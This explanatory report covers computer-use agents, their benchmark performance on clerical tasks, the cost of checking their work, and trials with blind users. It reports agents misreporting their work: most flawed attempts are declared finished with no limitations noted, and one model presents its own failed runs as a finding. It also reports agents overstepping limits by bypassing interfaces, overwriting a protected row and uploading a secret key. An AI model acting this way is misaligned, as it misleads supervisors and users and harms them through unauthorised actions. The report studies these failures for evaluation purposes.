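# Computer-use agents, accessibility and the automation of clerical work

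## What are computer-use agents, and what is claimed about them?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out requests by operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, much as a person would. For example, if someone types "book a room for Thursday's meeting", the agent opens the calendar, finds a free room and fills in the form. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both offer models that can do this, and university groups build and test their own agents.

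Almost from the start, researchers have predicted that computer-use agents will help people who find computers hard to use, because of a disability or lack of practice, and that agents will take over much routine office work. The two predictions often appear in the same paragraph of a paper, but the evidence for the first comes from trials with users, while the evidence for the second comes from benchmarks and employment figures.

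### The loop

Suppose an office assistant asks an agent to enter an emailed invoice into the company's purchase ledger, which is a form on a web page. The AI model that chooses the actions has no direct hold on the mouse. A second program, which developers call a harness, sits between the model and the computer and does the actual clicking. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, gives the exchange in five steps. For the invoice they would go roughly like this:

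1. The harness sends the model the assistant's request and tells it that it may operate the computer.
2. The model asks for a screenshot, receives a picture of the open email, and replies with an action or a short batch of actions, such as clicking on the ledger's tab.
3. The harness carries out those actions in order.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The picture now shows an empty form, so the model's next reply is to click on the supplier field and type the name.
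5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for any action. Its last message, perhaps "the invoice is in the ledger", goes to the assistant.

Computer-use agents rely on a small set of actions. OpenAI lists nine types, including clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and waiting. Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Computer use tool*, lists 17, one of which is a zoom for reading small print.

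No step in this loop checks the ledger. The run ends when the model outputs no more actions, or after a set number of rounds (ten by default in Anthropic's sample code). Anthropic warns that its model sometimes continues without checking that an action worked, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after every step. An agent can therefore report that it has finished when the amount field is still blank.

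Researchers who test agents deal with this by inspecting the end result. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for agents that work on websites, describes the loop mathematically. At step $t$ the computer is in state $s_t$, but the agent receives only a partial observation $o_t$, such as the open page without the rest of the ledger. The agent picks an action $a_t$. A transition function $T: S \times A \rightarrow S$ then gives the next state $s_{t+1}$, which produces a new observation $o_{t+1}$. A reward function $R: S \times A \rightarrow \{0,1\}$ gives 1 at the final step if the agent has achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. An invoice with the right supplier but the wrong amount would score 0. This all-or-nothing scoring is called strict completion.

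### What the agent reads

The "observation" can take three forms, and many agents combine them.

A screenshot is the most general form of input, because any program with a window can be captured in one. The model outputs a position in pixels, for instance 640 across and 60 down, and the harness clicks there. Small targets are harder to click accurately, and OpenAI advises developers to send screenshots at full resolution because this makes clicks more accurate.

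On the web, an agent can also read the page's code. A browser turns that code into a tree of objects, the Document Object Model, with an entry for every heading, link and field. This gives the agent exact text and targets, but the tree is large. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 1,135 elements per page in *MIND2WEB*, a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Giving all of them to a large language model was impractical or too expensive, so they had a small model rank the elements and select the 50 most promising. A larger model then chose which one to act on by answering a series of multiple-choice questions.

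The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the same structure, and browsers build it for assistive technology such as screen readers. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a page in a reference work for web developers, each entry has a name, a description, a role (what kind of thing it is) and a state (whether a box is ticked, for example). The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of a button for posting a comment. Its role is "button", its name is "Post Comment" and its state is "focusable", meaning that a user can reach it from the keyboard. In the ledger, the amount field would have its own entry, with a name taken from its label.

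Agents have come to rely on work that web developers originally did for disabled users. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a tool that works from both the accessibility tree and screenshots. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ* says that the agent in its Atlas browser interprets pages through the same labels and roles that support screen readers, and that a more accessible site is easier for the agent to understand. An unlabelled field may therefore cause trouble for both agents and people who use screen readers.

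How much each form adds depends on the task. In *VisualWebArena*, OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 7.25% of tasks when it had only the accessibility tree. Adding machine-written captions for the images raised that to 12.75%. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images reached 15.05% when it was also given a screenshot, and 16.37% when the screenshot had a numbered box around everything clickable. But Koh and colleagues designed every task to require visual understanding, such as picking out a green polo shirt whose listing does not mention the colour. The gap might be much smaller for a ledger made up of labelled text fields.

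### Scripts, code and screens

Robotic process automation, which offices used long before computer-use agents, repeats a fixed, pre-programmed sequence of clicks and keystrokes. Such a script could also enter invoices, provided that someone had set it up for that ledger and the form stayed the same. In an agent, the model chooses each action based on the request and the current screen (step 2 of the loop), so the agent can attempt a form that nobody prepared it for. It can also make mistakes, and can handle the same form differently from one day to the next.

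Setting up automation has also usually required specialists. Deng and colleagues say that earlier systems for automating websites often required programming skill, and they present requests in ordinary language as a way to lower that barrier.

A program can avoid the screen by editing a spreadsheet file directly or by sending data to another system through a programming interface. OpenAI's guide recommends code where a job involves loops or conditions, and says it can be faster. But many systems can only be operated through the screen. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), a worked example in which an agent fills in a web form, points to outside companies' dashboards, administration panels and "form-heavy workflows" that have no public programming interface. That description fits a fair amount of clerical work, including data entry, scheduling, filing, billing and record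 keeping. Agents can also combine the two methods. Anthropic's model typically uses a text editor and a command line alongside its mouse and keyboard, so an agent with a month of invoices might add them up with a short script and then type the totals into the ledger.

### The tools disabled people already use

Many disabled people use computers through assistive technology, and any benefit from agents has to be measured against it. *Tools and Techniques*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, surveys this technology. Screen magnifiers enlarge the display for people with some kinds of low vision. Selection switches and speech recognition serve people who cannot use a keyboard or mouse. Blind people often use a screen reader, which is software that speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display, a device with a row of usually 40 to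 80 characters that rise and fall under the fingertips. W3C's *Perception* notes that screen readers work much better when a page's code correctly marks headings, lists and buttons. Voice control also depends on the page's code. W3C's *Input* explains that a user who says "click send email" needs the button's name in the code to match the words on the screen.

All of these tools change how a person perceives the screen or gives commands to it, but the person still decides what to press. An agent takes over many of those decisions too. This might save a great deal of effort on a badly built page, but it also means the user may not know what happened along the way.

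### The claims

Deng and colleagues argued in June 2023 that agents could make the web easier to use, especially for people with disabilities or little familiarity with technology, who may struggle with complicated sites and "get overwhelmed by the options available". Their discussion of possible harms covers payments, false information and agents that get past security checks, but does not mention jobs.

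Deng and colleagues' experiments could not have settled the matter. The tasks came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and Deng and colleagues concede that this group may be more proficient on the web than most people. They left it to future work to collect tasks from people who face accessibility barriers. The agents also performed poorly. The best model got 52.0% of individual steps right on familiar websites, but one wrong step fails the whole task, and no model completed more than 7.1% of tasks in any of the tests.

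In January 2024, Koh and colleagues discussed accessibility and employment together in the closing section of *VisualWebArena*. They wrote that strong agents could make computer tasks more accessible, "potentially aiding individuals with disabilities or those lacking technical skills", and, in the next sentence, that agents could automate "large portions of routine computer work". They acknowledged that existing agents could not manage even simple tasks, and called for careful thought about the economic and social implications for employment if and when agents come into real-world use.

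The concession was fair at the time, since the best agent completed 16.4% of the 910 tasks, while people completed 88.7% of a sample of 230. Those people were seven college students, several of whom had helped to write tasks (though not the ones they attempted), so the results do not show how beginners would perform. The tasks were set on a shopping site, a classified advertisements site and a discussion forum, not in an office, so the paper's reference to "routine computer work" was a projection from other kinds of task. The paper does not define "routine". Labour economists use the word for tasks that a person or machine can do by following explicit rules, and some dull computer tasks do not fit that definition.

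The passage from *VisualWebArena* reappears word for word as the section on real-world impacts in *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, June 2025). The two papers have no author in common. The later one describes a method by which an agent takes notes on its past attempts and consults them on new tasks. The copied text includes the remark that agents are "insufficient for even simple tasks (as shown in this paper)", which refers to the results in *VisualWebArena*. Liu and colleagues' own agent completed 31.9% of the *VisualWebArena* tasks, nearly twice the earlier figure. The second appearance of the claims therefore adds no evidence for them.

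*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, June 2026), by three of the original authors, presents a system in which one model splits a job among several agents working in parallel. Its impact statement is newly written. The accessibility claim now concerns "users who have difficulty interacting with complex software interfaces", which does not distinguish disabled people from inexperienced ones. The claim about work is more specific than before, listing document editing, data entry, software configuration and information gathering among the tasks agents may automate. Koh and colleagues expect agents to be most useful when they relieve people of tedious tasks, but accept that wider use may affect jobs built around repetitive computer work. They ask developers to consider human oversight, the costs to workers of changing jobs, and designs that complement human labour.

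The line about agents failing at simple tasks is gone, which is reasonable because the paper cites three models that had scored above humans on a set of desktop tasks. The evidence for the other claims still comes from running the system on existing benchmarks, not from deploying it to real users.

The 2024 passage contains four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Agents help disabled people to use computers. The best evidence would be trials in which disabled people do real tasks both with an agent and with their usual assistive technology, and which record how much they finish, how long it takes and whether they notice the agent's mistakes.
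2. Agents help people with few technical skills. This calls for trials with inexperienced users, who have to put a request into words and then recognise whether the result is right.
3. Agents can automate large portions of routine computer work. Tests on realistic office tasks can show what agents are able to do, but only employers' records and employment data can show whether they have replaced anyone's work.
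4. Somebody should consider the effects on employment before agents go into use. This is a recommendation, so the evidence that bears on it is how well earlier forecasts of this kind turned out and whether an assessment ever changed what a developer or employer did.

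## How much office work can agents do today?

The best agents now do short, clearly specified jobs in ordinary office software almost without error. But in June 2026, the best agent on a test of long jobs still got about four in five at least partly wrong. Clerical work includes both short and long jobs, and an employer also has to pay someone to check whether a given result is right.

### Short tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint

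The clearest evidence on short tasks is *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models. The firm wrote 52 tasks for the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, each with a short brief and some files to edit. A simple task might be to add the missing June total to a table of office supplies. When the agent finishes, a program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

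The agent has to work with screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. It gets no accessibility tree, no text from inside the document and no direct access to the files. It has two hours and, for most tasks, 120 turns.

In Artificial Analysis's tests of browser use, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and the other two models scored at least 99.6%. Artificial Analysis had planned to release a benchmark, but it couldn't find a way to make the tasks harder that was fair and also separated the top models, so it published its findings instead.

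The three models differ much more in price. An attempt cost $0.17 with Terra and $2.90 with Opus 5.5, about 17 times as much for the same score. Terra needed 1.9 minutes per task, Astra 1.5 and Opus 7.8. Artificial Analysis calculated these times from how much text each model produces and how fast, so they leave out any time spent waiting for Excel to load.

The firm then had the models edit the same files by writing code instead of using a browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, and the cost fell to $0.087 for Terra and $0.94 for Opus. On a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, using code cut Terra's cost by about 80%. An office that can give an agent direct access to its files therefore has little reason to make it work through a graphical interface, except in systems that offer no other access.

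The errors that remain are hard to spot. Terra, Opus 5.5 and three other models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. They mostly misread values on the screen. Misreading caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points in each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. In the earlier invoice example, such an agent would enter the wrong amount in the right field and save it.

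Agents seldom disclose problems with their work in their closing messages. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. Running the task again helps only somewhat. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so two runs can agree and both be wrong.

### Longer jobs

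OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop agents, also consists of short tasks, 369 in total. They are set on a real Linux desktop, and a typical one takes a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a cleaned-up version. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a comparison of agents' speed, several developers have reported scores above the human level.

The group that maintains OSWorld thinks such scores overstate progress, because the tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs and end after a few self-contained actions. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaces them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

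One of these tasks is an expense claim, a typical clerical task. The agent has to read the reimbursement policy, fill in an outdated web portal, match emailed receipts to bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the employee can clear up, and a simulated user answers if the agent asks.

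XLANG Lab got about 90% of the tasks from a small team of trained annotators, who drew on tutorials, online discussions and their own work experience. The tasks are therefore careful reconstructions of office work rather than records of what a particular office did.

Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints. The best agent, Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but passed every checkpoint in only 20.6% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and passed every checkpoint in 13.0% of tasks.

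The two measures can differ widely. Suppose an agent has an independent 98% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints. It would pass all of them in $0.98^{27} \approx 0.58$ of tasks, so 42% of its completed tasks would contain at least one mistake. This is only an illustration, because real errors tend to cluster (two tasks caused most of the losses in the Artificial Analysis test). But a finance department may be as likely to return an expense claim with one wrong account code as one with five.

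Strict completion also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that *OSWORLD 2.0* compares by task length completed any task that should take more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that people could do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents. Some of the rest depended on quick reactions, such as closing a pop-up that kept moving. By the time the agent had found the close button in its screenshot and clicked, the button had moved.

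### What goes wrong

XLANG Lab's researchers read the agents' runs and found that the agents carried out individual steps well but lost track of the overall task. They concluded that most failures had little to do with operating the software or writing code. Four kinds of failure are directly relevant to office work.

- **Dropped constraints.** Agents forgot instructions about file formats or naming, or details that they had read a few hundred steps earlier. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the right evidence, but the exact daily allowances and attachments had gone astray by the time it submitted the form.
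- **Missed updates.** In a purchasing task, a chat message overruled an earlier instruction while the agent was reading another request, and a later correction changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often carried on with the old plan.
- **Guessing instead of asking.** A visa-related application lacked some financial evidence. The weaker agents submitted it incomplete, although they could have asked the simulated user for the missing papers.
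- **Skipped checks.** Agents treated pressing "submit" as the end of the job. Even when they noticed a problem, they often did not go back to fix it. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing them.

The purchasing task also shows that working through code is not always safer than using the visible program. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 worked mostly through the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one manager's approval.

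Some damage does not show up in the finished document. One agent uploaded a secret access key to a shared site along with a software project. Across 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for instance by pulling data from a web page's internal workings. A supervisor who read only the final report would not know this had happened.

### What kinds of work the tasks stand for

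XLANG Lab also matched each of its tasks to a family of occupations and used the total wages paid in those occupations as a rough measure of economic value. Preparing documents had the largest share, at 23.8% of the total, followed by software and database work at 17.8% and the analysis of finances and operations at 16.3%.

These percentages describe which kinds of paid work the tasks resemble, not how much of that work an agent can do, so multiplying them by the 20.6% completion rate would not give the share of the economy ready for automation. A simple count of the 108 tasks gives a different picture, with research, education and creative production making up over 40% and administrative and compliance work among several smaller groups. The document preparation share suggests that long clerical jobs are economically important, but agents' completion rate on those jobs could be higher or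 lower than the overall score.

### Newer models

Scores have risen since June, although the published figures are not entirely consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for the new model, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

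The scores of 54.8% and 72.6% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used an August version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. It also gave no strict completion scores, so it is unclear how many long jobs Astra gets entirely right. In June, extra computing effort had different effects on GPT-5.5 and the Claude models. Their partial scores were close, but they differed more in how many tasks they finished.

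OpenAI's comparison has no OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.1. According to a footnote, Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, whereas OpenAI's figures for Claude models come from the official settings. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use at lower cost.

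Even older models score higher on a separate benchmark. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 305 tasks, each with about nine subgoals that the agent has to reach in order. An AI judge then decides from the screenshots which subgoals the agent reached. Opus 4.8 came first again, reaching every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks.

The same model scores 77.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, partly because OSWorld-Pro's tasks are shorter. Opus 4.8 took an average of 67 steps on them, against 190 on OSWorld 2.0 when it made one action at a time. Wang and colleagues also used AI to generate the OSWorld-Pro tasks and removed any with unclear goals, while XLANG Lab deliberately hid information and changed instructions midway in OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal if the agent reached it at any point, so an agent could spoil its work later and still pass. OSWorld 2.0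 scores the final state, which is what an employer would receive.

OSWorld-Pro is most useful for measuring cost and wasted effort. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 74.4% at $0.51 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% at $9.56. In one run, Opus 5 reached every subgoal but spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Models also varied in how long they persisted with impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that did not exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent almost 40.

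### Errors in the benchmarks

Benchmark scores are also sometimes wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

Researchers found that 15.3% of the verdicts that an agent had failed a task were wrong. Usually the agent had done the task and the scoring program had rejected a valid answer. In other cases the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

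For OSWorld the figure was 17.5% (10 of 57 runs). If the same rate applied to Opus 4.8's failures on OSWorld-Verified, its score would rise from 83.5% to about 86%. The real correction might be bigger, because no agent can complete an impossible task, so such tasks make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. It might also be smaller, because Dong and colleagues did not look for runs that a benchmark had wrongly passed.

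Correcting wrong verdicts does not close the gap between short and long jobs. Dong and colleagues did not audit OSWorld 2.0, but even if 15.3% of its failure verdicts were wrong, the best strict score in June would have been about 33%. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures in WorkArena, the audited benchmark closest to clerical work, in which agents fill in forms and records in a business system.

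### Would an employer accept the work?

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The first round had 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

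Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those tasks. In one, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues point out that meeting 65% of the requirements does not necessarily mean being 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier ones.

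In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks. Again, none met the employee standard.

Epoch's work includes designing graphics and planning research, so it is a poor stand-in for billing or filing. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, which is mildly encouraging for automating clerical work. Hong and colleagues also dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

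Agents seem to find office work much harder when the information they need is scattered. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from multi-week projects, with thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The top model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks.

### What a ten-minute task costs

At $0.17 an attempt, the agent's fee can look trivial next to a wage. The cost of checking is often larger. Take a job that occupies a clerk for ten minutes, such as updating a monthly spending table. The agent's fee below comes from Artificial Analysis, and everything else is an assumption:

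- **Wage (assumed):** the clerk costs $24 an hour including the employer's other costs, which is $0.40 a minute or $4.00 for the task.
- **Agent's fee:** $0.17, the price of a GPT-6.1 Terra attempt in the browser. This assumes that the job resembles one of the 52 test tasks.
- **Checking (assumed):** the clerk checks every result for $c$ minutes and catches every error.
- **Errors (assumed):** a share $p$ of results contain an error, and the clerk then redoes the whole task.
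- **Left out (assumed to be zero):** the time it takes to write the request, the cost of setting up the agent, and the clerk's own mistakes.

The average cost of a correct result, in dollars, is then

$$0.17 + 0.40c + 4.00p$$

| Checking time | 2% of results wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.65 | $0.97 | $1.77 |
| 4 minutes | $1.85 | $2.17 | $2.97 |
| 8 minutes | $3.45 | $3.77 | $4.57 |

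The clerk working alone costs $4.00, so the agent saves money in every case but the last. Each extra minute of checking adds as much to the cost as a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. If 10% of results are wrong, the agent saves money only when the check takes less than about 8.6 minutes.

How long a check takes depends on the job. A clerk can compare one total with one receipt in seconds, but checking that an agent has copied 60 figures correctly may take nearly as long as copying them. The clerk cannot save time by checking only the results that the agent flags as doubtful, because the agents in the Artificial Analysis test rarely mentioned a problem.

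The fee matters more with an expensive model. With Opus 5.5 in the browser, at $2.90 and with 10% of results wrong, the employer saves money only if the check takes less than two minutes. If Opus can edit the file through code, at $0.94, the employer can spend more than six minutes on the check and still save money.

An employer might also skip the check. If 2% of results are wrong, a four-minute check is worth its cost only if an undetected error costs more than $84 on average. If 10% are wrong, the threshold drops to $20. It would therefore make sense to check supplier payments, where sending money to the wrong company could cost thousands, but not an internal list, where a typo might cost nothing.

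The same calculation is much less favorable to agents on the long tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*. At the assumed wage, 1.6 hours of a clerk's time costs $38.40. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, before any checking. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 but failed to complete 87% of tasks. If a clerk had to redo each of those from the beginning, the average cost would be about $59, again before checking. That is too pessimistic in one respect, because a clerk could often keep part of the agent's work. GPT-5.5 has also had several successors, and a model that completed more of these tasks at a lower cost could reverse the result.

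## How well do agents serve blind and low-vision people?

Most tasks take longer with a screen reader, so an agent could save more time, but checking its work also takes longer. In one early trial, blind people found controls about four times faster when they could ask for them in ordinary language. But in a three-week trial on people's own computers, an agent completed only about half of the commands it received, and participants often wanted help with tasks they were doing themselves, as well as a way to hand tasks over.

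### Why visual software is slow to use by ear

Suppose two people want to narrow the margins of a Word document. The sighted one looks along the ribbon, the strip of tabs and buttons at the top of the window, and clicks three times: Layout, Margins, Narrow. Kodandaram, Uckun and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Uniform Computer Interaction Experience for Blind Users through Large Language Models*, trace the same task for a blind user with a screen reader:

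1. Press Alt and H to move from the document to the ribbon.
2. Press the right arrow, listening to the name of each tab, until the screen reader announces "Layout".
3. Press the down arrow to go through the options on that tab, again listening to each one, until "Margins" comes up.
4. Open the Margins menu, move to "Narrow" and select it.

This route works for someone who already knows that margins are under Layout, but anyone else has to search the tabs one at a time. Keyboard shortcuts are quicker, but they differ between programs. The space bar pauses a video in VLC Media Player, while Windows Media Player uses Ctrl+P.

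*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people performed the same 60 everyday tasks on a Windows laptop. ("A11y" is a common abbreviation of "accessibility", and "CUA" stands for "computer-use agent".) The tasks included making a chart in Excel, adding a frying pan to a shopping basket and recording a calculation for a presentation. Sighted participants took an average of 92 seconds per task and completed 99% of them. Blind and low-vision participants took an average of 211 seconds and completed about 85%, although they had used screen readers for an average of 14 years.

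Blind and low-vision participants worked at almost the same pace as sighted participants (0.85 and 0.79 actions per second), but they needed many more actions per task, about 179 key presses against 73 mouse and keyboard actions. About 72% of those key presses were the Tab and arrow keys, which mostly move the user around the screen. These participants also paused to let the screen reader finish speaking, and often repeated an action to make sure it had worked.

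One task was to record a chosen area of the screen. All eight sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse, but none of the blind and low-vision participants managed it, because the keyboard method relied on complex shortcuts they did not know.

These participants might be somewhat faster on their own computers. They all controlled the researchers' laptop over a remote connection, and two found that their custom shortcuts did not work there.

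### Asking for a control by name

Kodandaram, Uckun and colleagues built a program called Savant so that users don't have to search for controls. Before its first use with an application, Savant automatically opens the tabs and menus and records the path to each control. When the user says "set the margin to narrow", OpenAI's GPT-4 matches the words to the control "Margins" and the value "Narrow". Savant then follows the recorded path, so it is simpler than a computer-use agent.

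The researchers tested Savant with 11 blind people who were proficient with JAWS, a widely used screen reader. Each participant worked in six applications: two with JAWS alone, two with Savant, and two with AccessBolt, an earlier research tool that gathers all the visible controls into one pop-up list.

| | JAWS alone | With AccessBolt | With Savant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 6 of 22 | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
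| Average time per task | 395 seconds | 159 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Average key presses | 319 | 163 | 44 |

The score for JAWS alone was low even though the tasks were small, such as flagging an email or inserting a pie chart. In eight of the 16 failures, participants ran out of time searching the visible controls for something that was inside a closed menu.

The trial suited Savant because most of the tasks required operating only a single control. Savant could not handle a request for two actions, such as "select this cell and add a note". Participants also had to repeat or rephrase their command in seven of the 18 tasks they completed. The results therefore provide good evidence that plain-language commands help people find controls, but little evidence about longer work. Every participant preferred Savant to the alternatives. One also wanted a keyboard version for places where talking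 to a computer is awkward, such as a library or a Zoom meeting.

### Three weeks of everyday use

In a later study, *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) put a full computer-use agent on blind people's own computers. They found that existing agents were generally designed for users who could watch the screen, so they built one called OLLA that people could operate with a screen reader. The user opens OLLA with a keyboard shortcut and gives it a command. At each step, OLLA sends the model a screenshot and the Windows equivalent of a web page's accessibility tree. OLLA gives audio feedback after every action and when the task is finished.

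Eight blind people aged 24 to 68 used OLLA for three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications, most often Word and Excel. Four people then judged the recordings:

- GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands.
- It completed part of another 34.3%. In these cases it got through an average of 68% of the necessary steps before something went wrong.
- It made no useful progress on the remaining 13.2%, or produced the wrong result.

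Success varied a lot between applications. GPT-5 completed 65% of the commands in Calculator, 53% in Word, 44% in Excel and 35% in OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program.

The researchers then ran the same commands through OLLA with four other models, opening a fresh copy of the application each time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5% of them and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%. Two small models with downloadable weights, UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL, completed 39.8% and 37.9%. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude could be due to chance.

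It is unclear whether the 52.5% figure overstates or understates how often OLLA gave people what they wanted. The 1,258 commands included only 304 distinct requests, because participants repeated some and reworded others. A request that worked on the third try would count as two failures and one success. But participants also sometimes stopped asking for things that had gone wrong. After trouble with advanced formatting in Word, some avoided similar tasks in OneNote. Some also did not use the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents, so the sample underrepresents the tasks where a mistake would be most serious.

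The researchers had also asked participants to give at least ten commands a day. Participants averaged between seven and eight, but the target may have led them to give some commands they didn't need.

A bigger limitation is that the study did not measure how the same people would have done with their screen readers alone, so its completion rate cannot show whether OLLA saved them time or wasted it. The Savant trial did make that comparison, but with much simpler tasks.

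### How the agent failed

Many of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts went wrong while it was looking for a control. In 25% of them, it tried to use something that did not match the screen. Asked to protect a document with a password, for example, it looked for the option on Word's Home tab, when it should have gone through the Review tab. In 21%, it failed to find a control that was hidden behind another one. (The researchers could give an attempt more than one label, so these shares may overlap.)

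The second problem could make an agent fail at a slight variation of a task it could do. GPT-5 could set a Word document's margins to "Narrow", which is on the Margins menu, but often failed to set custom margins, which required opening a separate window and filling in several boxes. In one case the agent reported that Word had no matching option. A user who has never explored that menu has little reason to doubt this.

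GPT-5 also followed a familiar procedure regardless of what was on the screen in 17% of the unsuccessful attempts. When a participant wanted to insert a comment, it went to the Review tab, as Microsoft's instructions recommend, although the Home tab it already had open had a comment button. In 11% of them, it chose a common default. One person who requested a 3D pie chart got the first ordinary pie chart on the list.

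Some attempts began well but then missed part of the request, much as agents lose track of instructions in longer office jobs. GPT-5 changed a font to Arial but did not set it to size 14, and it put a page number on the right of a footer instead of in the centre. Details like these were missed in 21% of the partly completed commands.

GPT-5 also sometimes stopped too late or too early. After creating a new sheet in Excel, it kept pressing the same button and made several more. When asked to save a file as a PDF, it chose the format but stopped before pressing Save. Such errors affected 18% of the partly completed commands.

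### Agents that have to work by keyboard

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also gave their 60 tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the top general-purpose model on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard. In the first condition, it could use the mouse and keyboard and see the whole screen. In the second, it could use only the keyboard. In the third, it could use both again but saw only part of the screen at a time, magnified to 150%.

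| | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision participants | 85% | 211 seconds |
| Sonnet 4.5, mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Sonnet 4.5, magnified view | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

When a blind or low-vision person hands an agent a whole task, the relevant success rate is 78.3%. The bottom two rows don't apply, because the user would have no reason to take away the agent's mouse or zoom in on its screen.

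The restricted conditions matter when a person and an agent share the work. A sighted user can watch the agent's pointer and take over if it moves toward the wrong button. A blind user can't, and a demonstration of mouse clicks is little use to someone who works by keyboard. An agent that worked well by keyboard could show this person a series of keystrokes to repeat later, or do the tedious part of a job and hand the rest back.

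Sonnet 4.5 was not ready for that. Blind participants usually corrected a mistake on the spot, whereas the keyboard-only agent often went back and repeated a long series of steps. It sometimes bypassed menus by typing long text commands, which is not how the participants worked. It also frequently stopped just before the final Save or Submit.

The keyboard-only condition is also a rough imitation of using a screen reader. NVDA, a free screen reader, was running, but the agent had no access to its speech. The agent could see the whole screen, which a blind user can't. If it had received NVDA's announcements, it might have noticed more of the dialog boxes that interrupted it. The magnified condition has no proper human comparison because only one participant used a magnifier.

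Even the unrestricted agent did slightly worse than the blind and low-vision participants, and took about 50% longer. For someone who wants to save time, the earlier calculation for office tasks can be done in seconds instead of dollars. Let $h$ be the time a task takes by hand, $a$ the time spent on an attempt with the agent (including the request and any checking), and $p$ the agent's chance of success. If the user has to start again by hand after every failure, the average time is

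$$a + (1-p)h$$

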